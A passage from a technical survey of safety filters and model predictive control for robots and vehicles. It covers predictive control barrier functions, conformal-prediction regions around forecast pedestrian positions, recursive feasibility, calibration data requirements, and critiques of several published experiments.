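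The single problem takes its limit from the previous plan, so a disturbance outside $\mathcal W$ can leave the system in a state where no plan meets the limit. One would then have to solve the slack problem again to get a new starting value, as the algorithm does at time zero. The two-stage algorithm avoids this weakness.

Didier and Zeilinger compared the two versions in simulation. A spacecraft had to approach a target orbit and stay near a set point while using little fuel. A car whose driver was destabilizing it had to return to a lane 0.4 metres wide while disturbances turned it by up to half a degree every 50 ms.

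| Measure | Two-stage robust PCBF | Multiobjective PCBF |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft: fuel use with disturbances | 2,038 | 1,551 |
| Spacecraft: fuel use without disturbances | 1,225 | 809 |
| Spacecraft: time per step | 234 ms | 148 ms |
| Car: time per step | 140 ms | 116 ms |

The multiobjective version used 24% less fuel with disturbances and approached the target more slowly. Almost half of the fuel it still used went into counteracting the disturbances, and no choice of $c_\alpha$ can remove that part. With $c_\alpha=0.5$, the car also returned to its lane more slowly. Solving one problem instead of two cut computing time by 17% to 37%, but the car's filter still needed more than two sampling periods per step, which made it too slow for the car on the hardware used. The neural filter is much faster, but it does not converge to the exact safe set as this formulation does.

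### Approximating a filter without leaving its feasible set

The approximation in *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* affects performance but not the safety constraints. Piecewise affine systems, such as a pendulum that swings freely on one side and presses against an elastic wall on the other, follow different linear equations in different regions. The filter relies on a fixed backup controller and has no slack-based recovery.

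Such a filter uses the derivative of the predicted path with respect to the current state. This derivative can have several values at the border between two regions or at a corner of the permitted set, so the proposed filter enforces the barrier condition for all of them. In a simulation that started at a corner of the permitted set, the pendulum exceeded its speed limit of 2 by 0.076 when the filter used one randomly chosen derivative, but stayed within the limit under the proposed filter. The proof requires the resulting control law to be locally Lipschitz continuous.

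If the input also determines which linear equation applies, the optimization has to choose among regions, which makes it slow. The faster version considers only inputs on the line between the backup input $u_{\text b}$ and the proposed input:

$$
u=u_{\text b}+\lambda\,(u_{\text{nom}}-u_{\text b}),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .
$$

An explicit formula gives the largest $\lambda$ that satisfies all the constraints, and $\lambda=0$ always satisfies them because the backup input is always admissible. The approximation can move the input further from the proposed one than necessary, but it cannot select an input that the exact filter would forbid. In a simulation of four heated rooms, two of which had a limit of 26 °C, the approximation was 10 to 100 times faster than the exact filter and kept both rooms within the limit, but it tracked temperature slightly less well in the other two. The neural PCBF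 has no comparable safeguard, because an error in the network changes the constraint itself.

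## Conformal regions as constraints in model predictive control

The robust filter of Didier and Zeilinger needs a fixed bound on the disturbances, which is impractical for pedestrians. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, instead calibrate the bound on recorded pedestrian movements. A neural network forecasts each pedestrian's future positions, conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to draw a circle around each forecast position, and the planner must stay outside the circles.

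Their controller uses MPC to plan its own route rather than to check another controller's proposals. A PSF would have the same constraints and the same main difficulty. New forecasts move the circles at every time step, so a problem that had a solution at one step may have none at the next.

### A radius for every step ahead

Let $Y_\tau$ be a pedestrian's position at time step $\tau$, and $\hat Y_{\tau|t}$ the forecast of that position made at time $t$. For every recorded trajectory in the calibration set, one runs the predictor on the first $t$ steps and computes the score

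$$
R_{\tau|t}=\lVert Y_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|t}\rVert .
$$

If there are several pedestrians, the score can be the largest of their errors. The radius $C_{\tau|t}$ is the conformal quantile of these scores. Each combination of $t$ and $\tau$ has its own radius, which usually grows with the number of steps ahead. Successive positions of one pedestrian depend on each other, so a whole trajectory counts as one calibration example and contributes one score to each radius.

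The robot has to avoid the pedestrians at all $T$ steps of its run, so all the regions it relies on must hold together. The union bound provides this: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the designer allows a failure probability of $\delta$ for the whole run and calibrates each radius at $\delta/T$, then

$$
P(\text{some region misses})\ \le\ \sum_{\tau=1}^{T}P\bigl(\lVert Y_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|0}\rVert>C_{\tau|0}\bigr)\ \le\ T\cdot\frac{\delta}{T}=\delta .
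$$

For 20 steps and $\delta=0.05$, each region needs 99.75% coverage. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a navigation controller for a robot balancing on a ball, uses radii that hold for each step separately and notes that a guarantee for the whole horizon would require dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps. Without this division, the union bound guarantees nothing for 20 regions with 95% coverage each, because the probability of at least one miss could be as high as 20 × 5% = 100%.

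The planner then keeps every planned position $x_\tau$ away from the forecast by the radius plus a safety margin $d_{\min}$:

$$
\lVert x_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|t}\rVert\ \ge\ d_{\min}+C_{\tau|t}.
$$

If the region contains the pedestrian, then the robot is at least $d_{\min}$ from the pedestrian by the triangle inequality. Lindemann and colleagues allow other safety conditions of the form $c(x,Y)\ge 0$. The constraint is then $c(x_\tau,\hat Y_{\tau|t})\ge L\,C_{\tau|t}$, where $L$ is the most $c$ can change per metre of pedestrian movement.

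Suppose the braking car needs 10 metres to stop and a pedestrian is predicted 12 metres ahead, after subtracting the safety margin. A conformal region with a radius of 1.5 metres leaves the car 10.5 metres, which is enough. A radius of 3 metres leaves 9 metres, which is one metre too short, so the control problem is infeasible.

The union bound alone can make this difference. If the forecast errors follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, raising the coverage from 95% to 99.75% enlarges the radius by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A radius of 1.5 metres becomes 2.12 metres, which leaves the car 9.88 metres to stop when it needs 10.

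More of this enlargement is unnecessary when the regions tend to miss in the same runs. If 20 regions miss independently with a probability of 0.25% each, at least one misses in 4.9% of runs, so the bound of 5% is nearly exact. If they all miss in the same runs, the true failure rate is only 0.25%. Pedestrian forecasts tend towards the second case, because someone who turns unexpectedly is far from the forecast at every later step. In a simulation with 20 steps and $\delta=0.05$, Lindemann and colleagues found that the regions computed at the start contained the whole trajectory in 498 of 500 tests (99.6%).

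Calafiore (2026) measured the same effect in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, using a linear system with a horizon of 15 steps and a permitted failure rate of 5%. Regions from a union bound failed to contain 2.5% of trajectories when the disturbances at different steps were independent and 0.6% when they were strongly correlated. Calibrating a single score for the whole trajectory reduced the total width of the margins by 17% in the independent case and 45% in the correlated one.

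### One plan and the whole run

A robot could compute one plan for the entire run at the start and follow it without taking further measurements. Lindemann and colleagues prove that this plan keeps the safe distance at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the planning problem has a solution. The plan must avoid the large circles around forecasts for distant times, so it takes wide detours or may not exist.

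With replanning, the robot executes only the first step of each plan. The safety of the run then depends only on the $T$ one-step-ahead regions, whose radii are $C_{1|0},C_{2|1},\dots,C_{T|T-1}$. As before, dividing $\delta$ by $T$ ensures that all of them hold at once with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The regions for later steps do not appear in this proof and only help keep the robot away from positions where the next optimization problem might have no solution. In 500 simulated runs among three pedestrians, replanning lowered the average cost, which penalized speed, from 414 to 367.1.

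The theorem for the whole run assumes that the problem has a solution at every time step, which is a much stronger condition than having one at the start. The 95% guarantee means that at most 5% of all runs stay feasible throughout and still violate the safe distance. If only half of all runs stay feasible, up to one in ten of those could be unsafe.

A second experiment shows how hard the conditions are to meet over longer runs. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. The car drove for 30 seconds and planned twice a second, for a total of 60 steps. No single plan existed for the whole run. The replanning controller looked only five seconds ahead, and its collision constraint had slack because the planner's simple car model did not match the simulator.

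The calibration data were also too scarce. With 1,500 calibration trajectories and $\delta=0.05$, dividing $\delta$ by 60 would have made every radius equal to the largest recorded error. Lindemann and colleagues divided by 30, which gives the second-largest error, and for each number of steps ahead they used the smallest of the radii computed for different times. Over 60 steps, a failure rate of $0.05/30$ per step guarantees 90% rather than 95%, even before accounting for the smaller radii and the slack. Only one of 100 test runs violated the safe distance, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover the controller used in those runs.

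### How a new forecast can remove every solution

The usual proof of recursive feasibility shifts the old plan forward by one step. This works when the constraints stay the same, but a new forecast changes them, and the shifted plan may cross a circle that has moved since the robot made the plan.

Suppose the car begins full braking 12 metres from the pedestrian's forecast position, and the conformal region around that position has a radius of 1.5 metres. The car has to stop within 10.5 metres and will stop after 10. A tenth of a second later, it is travelling at 9.5 m/s and is still on course to stop at the 10-metre mark, but a new forecast puts the pedestrian 11.2 metres from the starting point, with a region of radius 1.4 metres. The car would now have to stop within 9.8 metres of the starting point, so the problem is infeasible by 20 centimetres, even though the car has followed its plan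 exactly and both regions may well contain the pedestrian.

Lindemann and colleagues expect that changing regions will rarely cause difficulties, because the radius for a given moment shrinks as that moment approaches. The example shows that shrinking is not enough. The old plan is certain to remain feasible only if the new circle lies inside the old one, which requires

$$
\lVert \hat Y_{\tau|t+1}-\hat Y_{\tau|t}\rVert+C_{\tau|t+1}\ \le\ C_{\tau|t}.
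$$

In the example, the centre moves by 0.8 metres and the radius shrinks by only 0.1 metres. Such shifts are normal because a good predictor revises its forecast whenever it receives new data.

A fixed-length horizon adds another problem, because each new plan extends one step past the previous plan, which contains no input for that step. A terminal set solves this for stationary obstacles, since a stopped car can stay where it is. Among pedestrians, this solution can fail because a later forecast can place a conformal region over the stopped car.

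### Keeping the least restrictive region

Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, solve both problems. Their controller always plans to the end of the run, so the horizon shrinks by one step each time and no new step appears. It also remembers all earlier forecasts. A planned position only has to satisfy the constraint from one of them, which for a single pedestrian means

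$$
\max_{0\le s\le t}\bigl\{\lVert x_{\tau|t}-\hat Y_{\tau|s}\rVert-C_{\tau|s}\bigr\}\ \ge\ d_{\min}.
$$

At time $t+1$, the maximum includes one more forecast, so it cannot decrease. Every position that the constraint permitted at time $t$ is therefore still permitted at time $t+1$. The robot moves exactly as its model predicts, so the rest of the old plan remains a solution. Feasibility at the start therefore implies feasibility for the whole run. The proof needs no terminal set because the run ends where the plan ends. In the example, the car may still use the first forecast, which lets it stop within 10.5 metres, so full braking remains a solution.

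Ignoring the newer and stricter forecast looks reckless, but it does not weaken the probability statement. Suppose that all regions, for every forecast time and every later step, contain the pedestrian. Then any single earlier constraint is enough for safety, because

$$
\lVert x_\tau-Y_\tau\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert x_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|s}\rVert-\lVert Y_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|s}\rVert\ \ge\ (d_{\min}+C_{\tau|s})-C_{\tau|s}=d_{\min}.
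$$

The controller can therefore choose freely among the forecasts, even after seeing all of them. If the 11.2-metre and 12-metre forecasts are both correct within their radii, the pedestrian is at least 10.5 metres from the starting point, and the stricter limit of 9.8 metres was unnecessary.

This argument fails if the coverage guarantee applies to each region separately and not to all of them jointly. Suppose two regions each fail to contain the pedestrian's position in 5% of runs, but never in the same run. The controller uses the region that leaves the car more room. When a region misses because the pedestrian is closer than predicted, that region is likely to be the one the controller uses, so the controller may use a wrong region in up to 10% of runs. The one-step-ahead regions of Lindemann and colleagues do not help either, because the relaxed constraint may use a forecast made many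 steps earlier.

Stamouli and colleagues therefore calibrate all regions together. Their score for a trajectory is its largest normalized error over all forecast times and all steps ahead:

$$
R=\max_{0\le t<\tau\le T}\ \frac{\lVert Y_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|t}\rVert}{\sigma_{\tau|t}} .
$$

The number $\sigma_{\tau|t}$ is the largest error in the training data for that pair of times. It keeps the large errors of long-range forecasts from dominating the score. The radii are $C_{\tau|t}=q\,\sigma_{\tau|t}$, where $q$ is the conformal quantile of the scores. For example, if $q$ is 0.8 and the largest training errors were 0.5 metres two steps ahead and 2 metres ten steps ahead, the radii are 0.4 and 1.6 metres. All regions hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, without a union bound.

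A run of 20 steps has 210 such regions, so covering them all by a union bound would take far more data. The table gives the smallest number of calibration trajectories for which the radii are finite at $\delta=0.05$:

| Steps in the run | Union bound over one-step-ahead regions | Union bound over all regions | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 399 | 4,199 | 19 |
| 60 | 1,199 | 36,599 | 19 |
| 100 | 1,999 | 100,999 | 19 |

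At these minimum numbers, every radius depends on the largest score in the calibration set, so practical applications need more calibration data. With a joint score, one badly predicted moment also gives the whole trajectory a high score and enlarges every circle.

The larger drawback is the length of the horizon. The first optimization problem has to find a plan for the whole run when the forecasts are least accurate, and the theorem guarantees nothing if this problem has no solution. This happened in the 30-second CARLA drive, although its union-bound radii may have been larger than jointly calibrated radii would have been.

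The relaxed constraint also excludes nothing when forecasts contradict each other. If a new forecast put the pedestrian 8 metres from the starting point with a radius of 1.4 metres, the new region would not overlap the old one. Every position would then lie outside at least one region and satisfy the constraint. At least one region must be wrong in such a case, which is among the failures the theorem permits. A controller could easily detect the contradiction and brake, but the published algorithm has no such rule.

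### The comparative experiment

Stamouli and colleagues compared their controller with the one from 2023 in a simulation where a robot had twenty 0.125-second steps to get past three pedestrians and reach a target. They used 2,000 trajectories to train the predictor, 610 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and permitted a failure rate of 10%. Their joint method uses the 550th smallest of the 610 calibration scores. The older method uses a union bound, which limits each region's failure rate to 0.5%, so it uses the 608th smallest score for every region.

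| | Joint score, relaxed constraint | Union bound, latest forecast only |
|---|---|---|
| Test trajectories inside the regions | 973 of 1,000 | 984 of 1,000 |
| Target judged safe at the start | Yes | Yes |
| Target judged safe at time step 2 | Yes | No |
| Outcome of the illustrated run | Feasible throughout | Infeasible at time step 2 |

The older controller failed in the same way as the braking car. At time step 2, a new region for one pedestrian's final position covered the target where the robot had to end its run. The new controller could still use the region from the start, which did not cover the target, and its regions were also smaller. Stamouli and colleagues illustrate this with a single test trajectory, so the experiment shows that the failure happens but not how often.

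The coverage of 97.3% is surprisingly high. A joint score calibrated at 90% should cover close to 90% of new trajectories, and with this amount of data, chance explains only two or three percentage points of the difference. The rest must have another cause, such as test trajectories that were easier to predict or a count that included only some of the regions. Regions with coverage closer to 90% would have given the robot more room.

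### Fixing the regions before the run

Forecasts of pedestrians change during a run, but some uncertainty has a distribution that the designer can calibrate once and then leave alone. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, consider a system $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$ with known matrices and random disturbances $w_t$ of unknown distribution. As in the robust PCBF, the planner works with a nominal state $z$ and input $v$. With $e=x-z$ for the error and the feedback law $u_t=v_t+Ke_t$, the system splits into two parts:

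$$
z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bv_t,\qquad e_{t+1}=(A+BK)e_t+w_t .
$$

Because the second equation does not depend on the plan, one can compute errors from recorded disturbances and use them to calibrate the error regions for the whole run before it begins. The score of an error trajectory is its largest error, measured at each step relative to the usual spread at that step. This gives an ellipsoid $\mathcal E_t$ for every time $t$, and with the chosen probability, the error stays inside $\mathcal E_t$ at every time in the run. The planner then tightens the limits at time $t$ to leave room for every error in $\mathcal E_t$.

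The controller is recursively feasible, meaning that if the first planning problem has a solution, so do all later ones. This is because it starts each new nominal plan from the nominal state that the previous plan predicted, rather than from the measured state. A disturbance can still push the real state out of its region and cause a violation, but it cannot make the planning problem infeasible, because it never enters the constraints. The shifted plan from the first section therefore works as it would without disturbances. It needs a terminal set that satisfies the tightened constraints of every time step, which allows the horizon to be much shorter than the run.

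Vogel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum over 100 steps, with a horizon of 20 steps and a permitted failure rate of 10%. They used 250 disturbance trajectories to estimate the spread and another 500 for calibration. With noisy measurements, the regions contained 92.3% of 1,000 new error trajectories, close to the required 90%. The pendulum stayed within its limits in 99% of runs, because its target was well inside them and many errors outside the regions did not cause a violation. With exact measurements, replanning achieved an objective value 1.9% lower than a single plan with the same regions.

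The comparison regions used only the mean and variance, with Chebyshev's inequality and a union bound over 120 steps. They must extend 49 standard deviations from the centre to guarantee 90% coverage, whereas 3.8 would be enough for normally distributed errors, even with the union bound. The conformal regions were smaller than the Chebyshev regions and needed no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

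This method requires a known linear model and disturbance recordings as long as the run plus one horizon. The guarantee ends with the last calibrated step, and a longer run needs wider margins because a large error has more chances to occur. The controller also cannot relax its constraints after a favourable disturbance. If a disturbance pushes the pendulum towards the middle of its permitted range, the next plan still starts from the old nominal state.

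Calafiore's controller does restart from the measured state, so errors accumulate over only one horizon. But a large error in the first step can make the next optimization problem infeasible. The calibration in the experiments limits this risk to 4.71% per update, with 95% confidence in the calibration set. Calafiore uses another union bound to add up the risks over a whole deployment, and the total exceeds 100% after 22 updates. The simulations ran for 35 updates, so the bound gave no guarantee for them, although none of the 40 runs failed. A backup controller could guarantee safety without a time limit, but someone would again have to supply a fixed bound on the disturbances.

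The same study shows that smaller margins do not always enlarge the feasible set by much. The recursive feasibility proof requires each step's region to have room for the shifted error from the step before, so Calafiore had to enlarge the calibrated regions again. With strongly correlated disturbances, the enlarged regions left 407 of 475 starting states feasible, compared with 395 for the union bound. Before the enlargement, the margins had been 35.5% smaller in total.

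### Pedestrians who react to the car

In the linear system, the error distribution cannot depend on the plan. Lindemann et al. and Stamouli et al. have to assume that this also holds for pedestrians, so that the robot's movements do not change how they walk. But people step back from a fast car and walk in front of a slow one, so a new plan can invalidate the data used to set its safety margin.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moved away from an approaching car, using a predictor that assumed the pedestrian would ignore the car. A fixed radius of about 0.54 had near-zero coverage once the car was driving its planned route, so the 90% guarantee no longer held. Low coverage does not necessarily mean collisions in this case, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

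Their method alternates between driving and recalibrating. It starts with a radius $r_0$ large enough to be safe, collects data under the current plan and computes the conformal radius $q_j$ for that plan. The next radius must also cover the pedestrian's reaction to the change of plan:

$$
r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\kappa\,\lvert r_{j+1}-r_j\rvert .
$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how far other agents change their paths per metre of change in the radius. If $q_j\le r_j$ and $\kappa<1$, the smallest solution is $r_{j+1}=(q_j+\kappa r_j)/(1+\kappa)$. In a quadcopter test, $\kappa$ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 metres and the data gave a conformal radius of about 1.31 metres, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. After several more rounds, the radius settled near 1 metre. In the pedestrian test, it settled at about 0.78 and kept the required coverage. The guarantee applies to each round with high probability,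 but it requires a valid $\kappa$ and a planning problem that has a solution.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly, until the radius and the other agents' behaviour stop changing. They prove that this process converges if the radius and the behaviour each respond weakly enough to changes in the other. In simulations with two and three agents, their method had success rates up to 9.6% higher than other conformal methods.

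Pedestrians' behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the car, such as denser traffic. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) enlarge the radius enough to cover all distributions within a chosen distance of the calibration data. To keep the increase small, they generate synthetic forecast errors for the conditions the car observes. In their simulations, plans made once with the 2023 method's fixed calibration often violated the safe distance after a shift. Replanning prevented many of the collisions even where coverage had fallen, and the enlarged regions kept safety near 100%. Generating the data and planning took less than half a second per step, but the simulated vehicle's time step was an eighth of a second.

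Their theorem again assumes that a solution exists at every time step, and the enlarged radius makes this assumption harder to satisfy. The braking car with a radius of 1.5 metres has half a metre to spare, so no solution exists if the correction is larger than that.

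## A conformal filter for a learned navigation policy

The planners in the previous section choose the robot's route themselves. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) uses the same calibrated circles in a safety filter, so that a robot can keep a navigation policy it has already learned. The policy proposes actions, a predictor forecasts where the other agents will go, and a second neural network adjusts the actions to keep the robot outside the circles. Unlike a PSF, this filter doesn't solve an optimization problem while the robot is moving. It always returns an action, but the action isn't guaranteed to be safe.

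### From forecast to action

At time $t$, the filter receives the robot's state $x_t$ and the positions of the other agents. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) uses the agents' past positions to forecast the next $H$ positions of every agent $j$, written $\hat Y^j_{t+h|t}$. The algorithm then simulates what the learned policy $\pi$ would do if these forecasts were exact, which gives a nominal trajectory $\bar x_{t+1},\dots,\bar x_{t+H}$.

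The filter network receives the forecasts, the nominal trajectory with its inputs, and the conformal radii $C_{t+h}$. It returns $H$ inputs, which would take the robot through the states $\hat x_{t+1},\dots,\hat x_{t+H}$. The robot applies the first input, and the procedure starts again at the next time step. Ideally, the network would solve

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & \sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert \bar x_{t+h}-\hat x_{t+h}\rVert^2\\
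\text{subject to}\quad & \lVert \hat x_{t+h}-\hat Y^j_{t+h|t}\rVert\ \ge\ \epsilon+C_{t+h}\quad\text{for all } h \text{ and } j,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\epsilon$ is the minimum distance to the other agents.

A PSF compares only the first input with the proposed one, whereas this filter is meant to keep the whole trajectory close to the nominal one. It also has no terminal set, so a plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead to an unavoidable collision. Strawn and colleagues use seven steps of 0.1 seconds. The braking car from the first section, travelling at 10 m/s with 8 metres to the obstacle, could keep its speed over that horizon and still have a metre left, although it needs 10 metres to stop. In their simulator, longer horizons brought negligible improvement.

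### Avoidance as a training penalty

Strawn and colleagues solve the problem only approximately, by adding the constraints to the loss that the network minimizes during training. They do not specify the penalty, but a typical choice would be

$$
\sum_{h}\lVert \bar x_{t+h}-\hat x_{t+h}\rVert^2+\rho\sum_{h,j}\max\bigl(0,\ \epsilon+C_{t+h}-\lVert \hat x_{t+h}-\hat Y^j_{t+h|t}\rVert\bigr)^2 .
$$

Each term in the second sum is a squared slack, so the calculation for quadratic penalties in one-step filters also applies here. If a nominal position lies 0.5 metres inside the forbidden circle and the robot can move freely, the optimal slack is $0.5/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho=9$, the robot would still be 5 centimetres inside the circle.

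Training is another source of violations. The loss is averaged over many scenes, so training can produce a network that makes a large violation in a rare scene if this improves its imitation of the policy in common ones. The network may also generalize badly to unseen scenes. It outputs only the control inputs, not the violation of each plan, which a filter with slack variables computes and can report. With four other agents, 28 distance comparisons would show whether a plan avoids the circles, but the published algorithm applies the first input without this check.

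The probabilistic guarantee therefore depends on training. Strawn and colleagues assume that the trained filter achieves the objective above, and acknowledge that approximate training can break the guarantee. The network returns an action even if the circles leave the robot no permitted position.

Strawn and colleagues set the distance $\epsilon$ to 0.5 in their experiments and describe it as the agent radius. If positions refer to the centres of the agents and both agents have that radius, they touch at a distance of 1, so the constraint would permit some collisions even with perfect forecasts.

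### How many trajectories the calibration needs

The experiments use an error rate of $\delta=0.01$, runs of about $T=80$ steps and $n=1{,}000$ calibration trajectories. To cover a whole run by the union bound, the algorithm allows each region a failure probability of

$$
\bar\delta=\frac{\delta}{T}=\frac{0.01}{80}=0.000125 .
$$

It sorts the 1,000 scores, appends infinity as the 1,001st value and takes as radius the value with rank

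$$
p=\lceil (n+1)(1-\bar\delta)\rceil=\lceil 1001\times 0.999875\rceil=\lceil 1000.87\rceil=1001 .
$$

The stated rule thus selects the appended infinity, which makes the circle's radius infinite, so no robot can stay outside it. A finite radius requires $(n+1)\bar\delta\ge 1$, or at least 7,999 calibration trajectories.

| Failure rate per region | Rank with 1,000 scores | Resulting radius | Fewest scores for a finite radius |
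|---|---|---|---|
| δ/T = 0.000125 | 1,001 | Infinite | 7,999 |
| δ/H ≈ 0.00143 | 1,000 | Largest score | 699 |
| δ = 0.01 | 991 | Tenth-largest score | 99 |

The finite radii that Strawn and colleagues report are inconsistent with their stated rule and sample size. Dividing by the horizon $H=7$ instead of $T$ would give a finite radius, but the guarantee would cover only the seven steps of one forecast. Even if every radius were the largest of 1,000 scores, each region could miss with probability $1/1001$, so the union bound guarantees only 92% joint coverage over 80 one-step-ahead regions, rather than 99%.

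The simulator could have supplied enough data. For each number of agents, Strawn and colleagues generated 20,000 training trajectories, half for the predictor and half for the filter. Moving 6,999 of them to the calibration set would have given a finite radius, although it would have equaled the largest calibration score. With a joint score for the whole run, like the one Stamouli and colleagues use, 99 trajectories would be enough.

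The algorithm also computes only seven radii, one for each number of steps ahead, whereas Lindemann and colleagues use one for every pair of forecast time and target time. A radius calibrated on forecasts made at one time has no guarantee for forecasts made at another, such as the start of a run, when the predictor has seen little of the agents' movement.

### Results among two, four and six agents

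The tests took place in a simulator for collision avoidance, where a robot with the steering geometry of a bicycle had to reach a goal among two, four or six other agents. Strawn and colleagues trained one filter for each of two nominal controllers. GA3C-CADRL (GA3C for short) is a reinforcement learning policy that moves quickly but sometimes collides. ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, is a more cautious geometric method in which each agent chooses a velocity that avoids the others. They ran 1,000 tests for each number of agents. With four agents, the results were:

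| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Distance from other agents | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C | 49 | 14 | 2.84 m | 7.50 s |
| GA3C with filter | 10 | 8 | 3.06 m | 8.28 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 3.20 m | 8.68 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 3.13 m | 8.41 s |

The filter helped GA3C most. Collisions fell by 80%, from 4.9% to 1.0% of runs, while the time to goal rose by about 10%. Ten collisions in 1,000 runs match the chosen $\delta$, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The match also does not confirm the theory, which requires valid radii and a filter that always meets its constraints.

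ORCA's collisions fell from three to two, too small a change to be meaningful. Its timeouts fell from 27 to 15, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two sets of runs were independent. If no run counted as both a collision and a timeout, GA3C and ORCA succeeded almost equally often with the filter, in 982 and 983 of 1,000 runs, compared with 937 and 970 without it.

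The drop in timeouts is surprising for a filter meant only to add caution, and it suggests that the network does more than correct unsafe actions. The network generates a new trajectory at every step, so its output can differ from the policy's even when the proposed action is safe. Strawn and colleagues attribute such differences to the conformal constraints, imperfect training and limited data. They do not compare the filter with one trained on forecasts without margins, so it is unknown how much the conformal radii contribute to the improvement.

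In their summary of the results, they report 80% fewer collisions with GA3C, 67% fewer failures with ORCA and paths 18% shorter than those of a filter based on Gaussian uncertainty. The 80% agrees with the table. The 67% does not come from the four-agent results, where timeouts fell from 27 to 15, a reduction of 44%. They also plot averages over the three agent counts, but do not say which data the 67% refers to.

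The 18% matches a difference in time. With four agents, the conformal filter reached the goal in 8.28 seconds, 17.6% less than the Gaussian version's 10.05 seconds. The table for this comparison gives no path lengths. The Gaussian version also kept the robot further from the other agents, at 3.86 metres instead of 3.06, and its regions contained the agents 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the conformal filter. Without a collision count for the Gaussian version, we cannot tell whether the extra distance was unnecessary.

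### The assumption that nobody reacts

This calibration, like the one in the previous section, assumes that the robot does not influence how the other agents move. But in the simulator, every other agent runs CADRL, a learned policy meant to avoid collisions the way pedestrians do, so the agents tend to react when the robot comes close.

Strawn and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly. They divided test trajectories into four groups by the smallest distance between any two agents, with boundaries at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres, and compared the forecast errors one, four and seven steps ahead. The error histograms for the three groups with the smallest distances looked nearly identical. The group with the largest distances differed somewhat, but it contained fewer trajectories.

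Forecasts in this test were about equally accurate in close and moderately distant encounters, but the test does not show whether they stay as accurate when the robot's policy changes. Testing that would require running each scene twice from the same starting point, once with the learned policy and once with the filter, and comparing the forecast errors. Histograms are also poorly suited to this question because they mainly display common errors, while the radius depends on the largest ones.

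The 99% coverage is better evidence because it comes from 1,000 additional runs with the filter in control. It meets the target if it is the share of whole runs covered, but if it is the share of individual positions, it is below the 99.99% that $\delta/T$ requires of each region.

Strawn and colleagues also argue that a small shift causes only a small loss of coverage. *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this kind, which limits the loss to the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. But even a small loss can matter when the permitted error rate is tiny. If that distance is 0.1%, the failure bound for one region rises from 0.0125% to 0.1125%, and the bound for 80 steps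 rises from 1% to 9%.

### When one calibration is too wide or too narrow

Reactions can make a fixed radius wrong in either direction. Binny and Dixit call the effect endogenous distribution shift, because the robot's own change of controller causes it. In simulations, Binny and Dixit compared a single calibration with their method of repeated recalibration. The table gives the share of positions outside the conformal regions:

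| Method | Two agents, target 15% | Three agents, target 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Repeated calibration and retrained predictor | 4.1% | 7.1% |

In the two-agent runs, only one agent used conformal margins. A single calibration made that agent so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and it succeeded in 90.5% of runs, compared with 96.5% after repeated calibration. In the three-agent runs, all the agents used margins and reacted to one another, and the miss rate after a single calibration was four times the permitted rate. Repeated calibration brought the miss rate close to the target, but the regions started changing again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. Retraining the predictor in each round gave the best three-agent results, with no collisions and a 97% success rate.

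Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested a setup much closer to the filter of Strawn and colleagues. A quadcopter flew with a reinforcement learning policy that ignored five other quadcopters, and a one-step barrier filter corrected its actions. The barrier constraint was hard and included the conformal radius. All four calibration rules they compared, including those with a fixed radius, kept every run safe. They attribute this to the other quadcopters having trained together to avoid collisions, so that their policies were already adapted to cautious behaviour and changing the radius altered their movements little.

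The agents around Strawn and colleagues' robot are also trained to avoid collisions, so the filter's good coverage may not carry over to pedestrians, who have not learned to expect such a robot. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' test with a car and a pedestrian, recalibrating in every round was not enough by itself. When the new radius did not allow for the pedestrian's reaction to the next change of plan, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had settled.

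### What a guarantee for reacting agents can cover

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) distinguishes methods by when their guarantees apply. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' guarantee holds after each policy update, while Binny and Dixit's holds only once behaviour and radius have stopped changing. Methods that adjust the radius online control only the long-run average miss rate.

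Guaranteeing each update requires data from every round. To be 95% confident in a particular calibration set, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues lower the permitted error rate $\alpha$ to

$$
\bar\alpha=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}} .
$$

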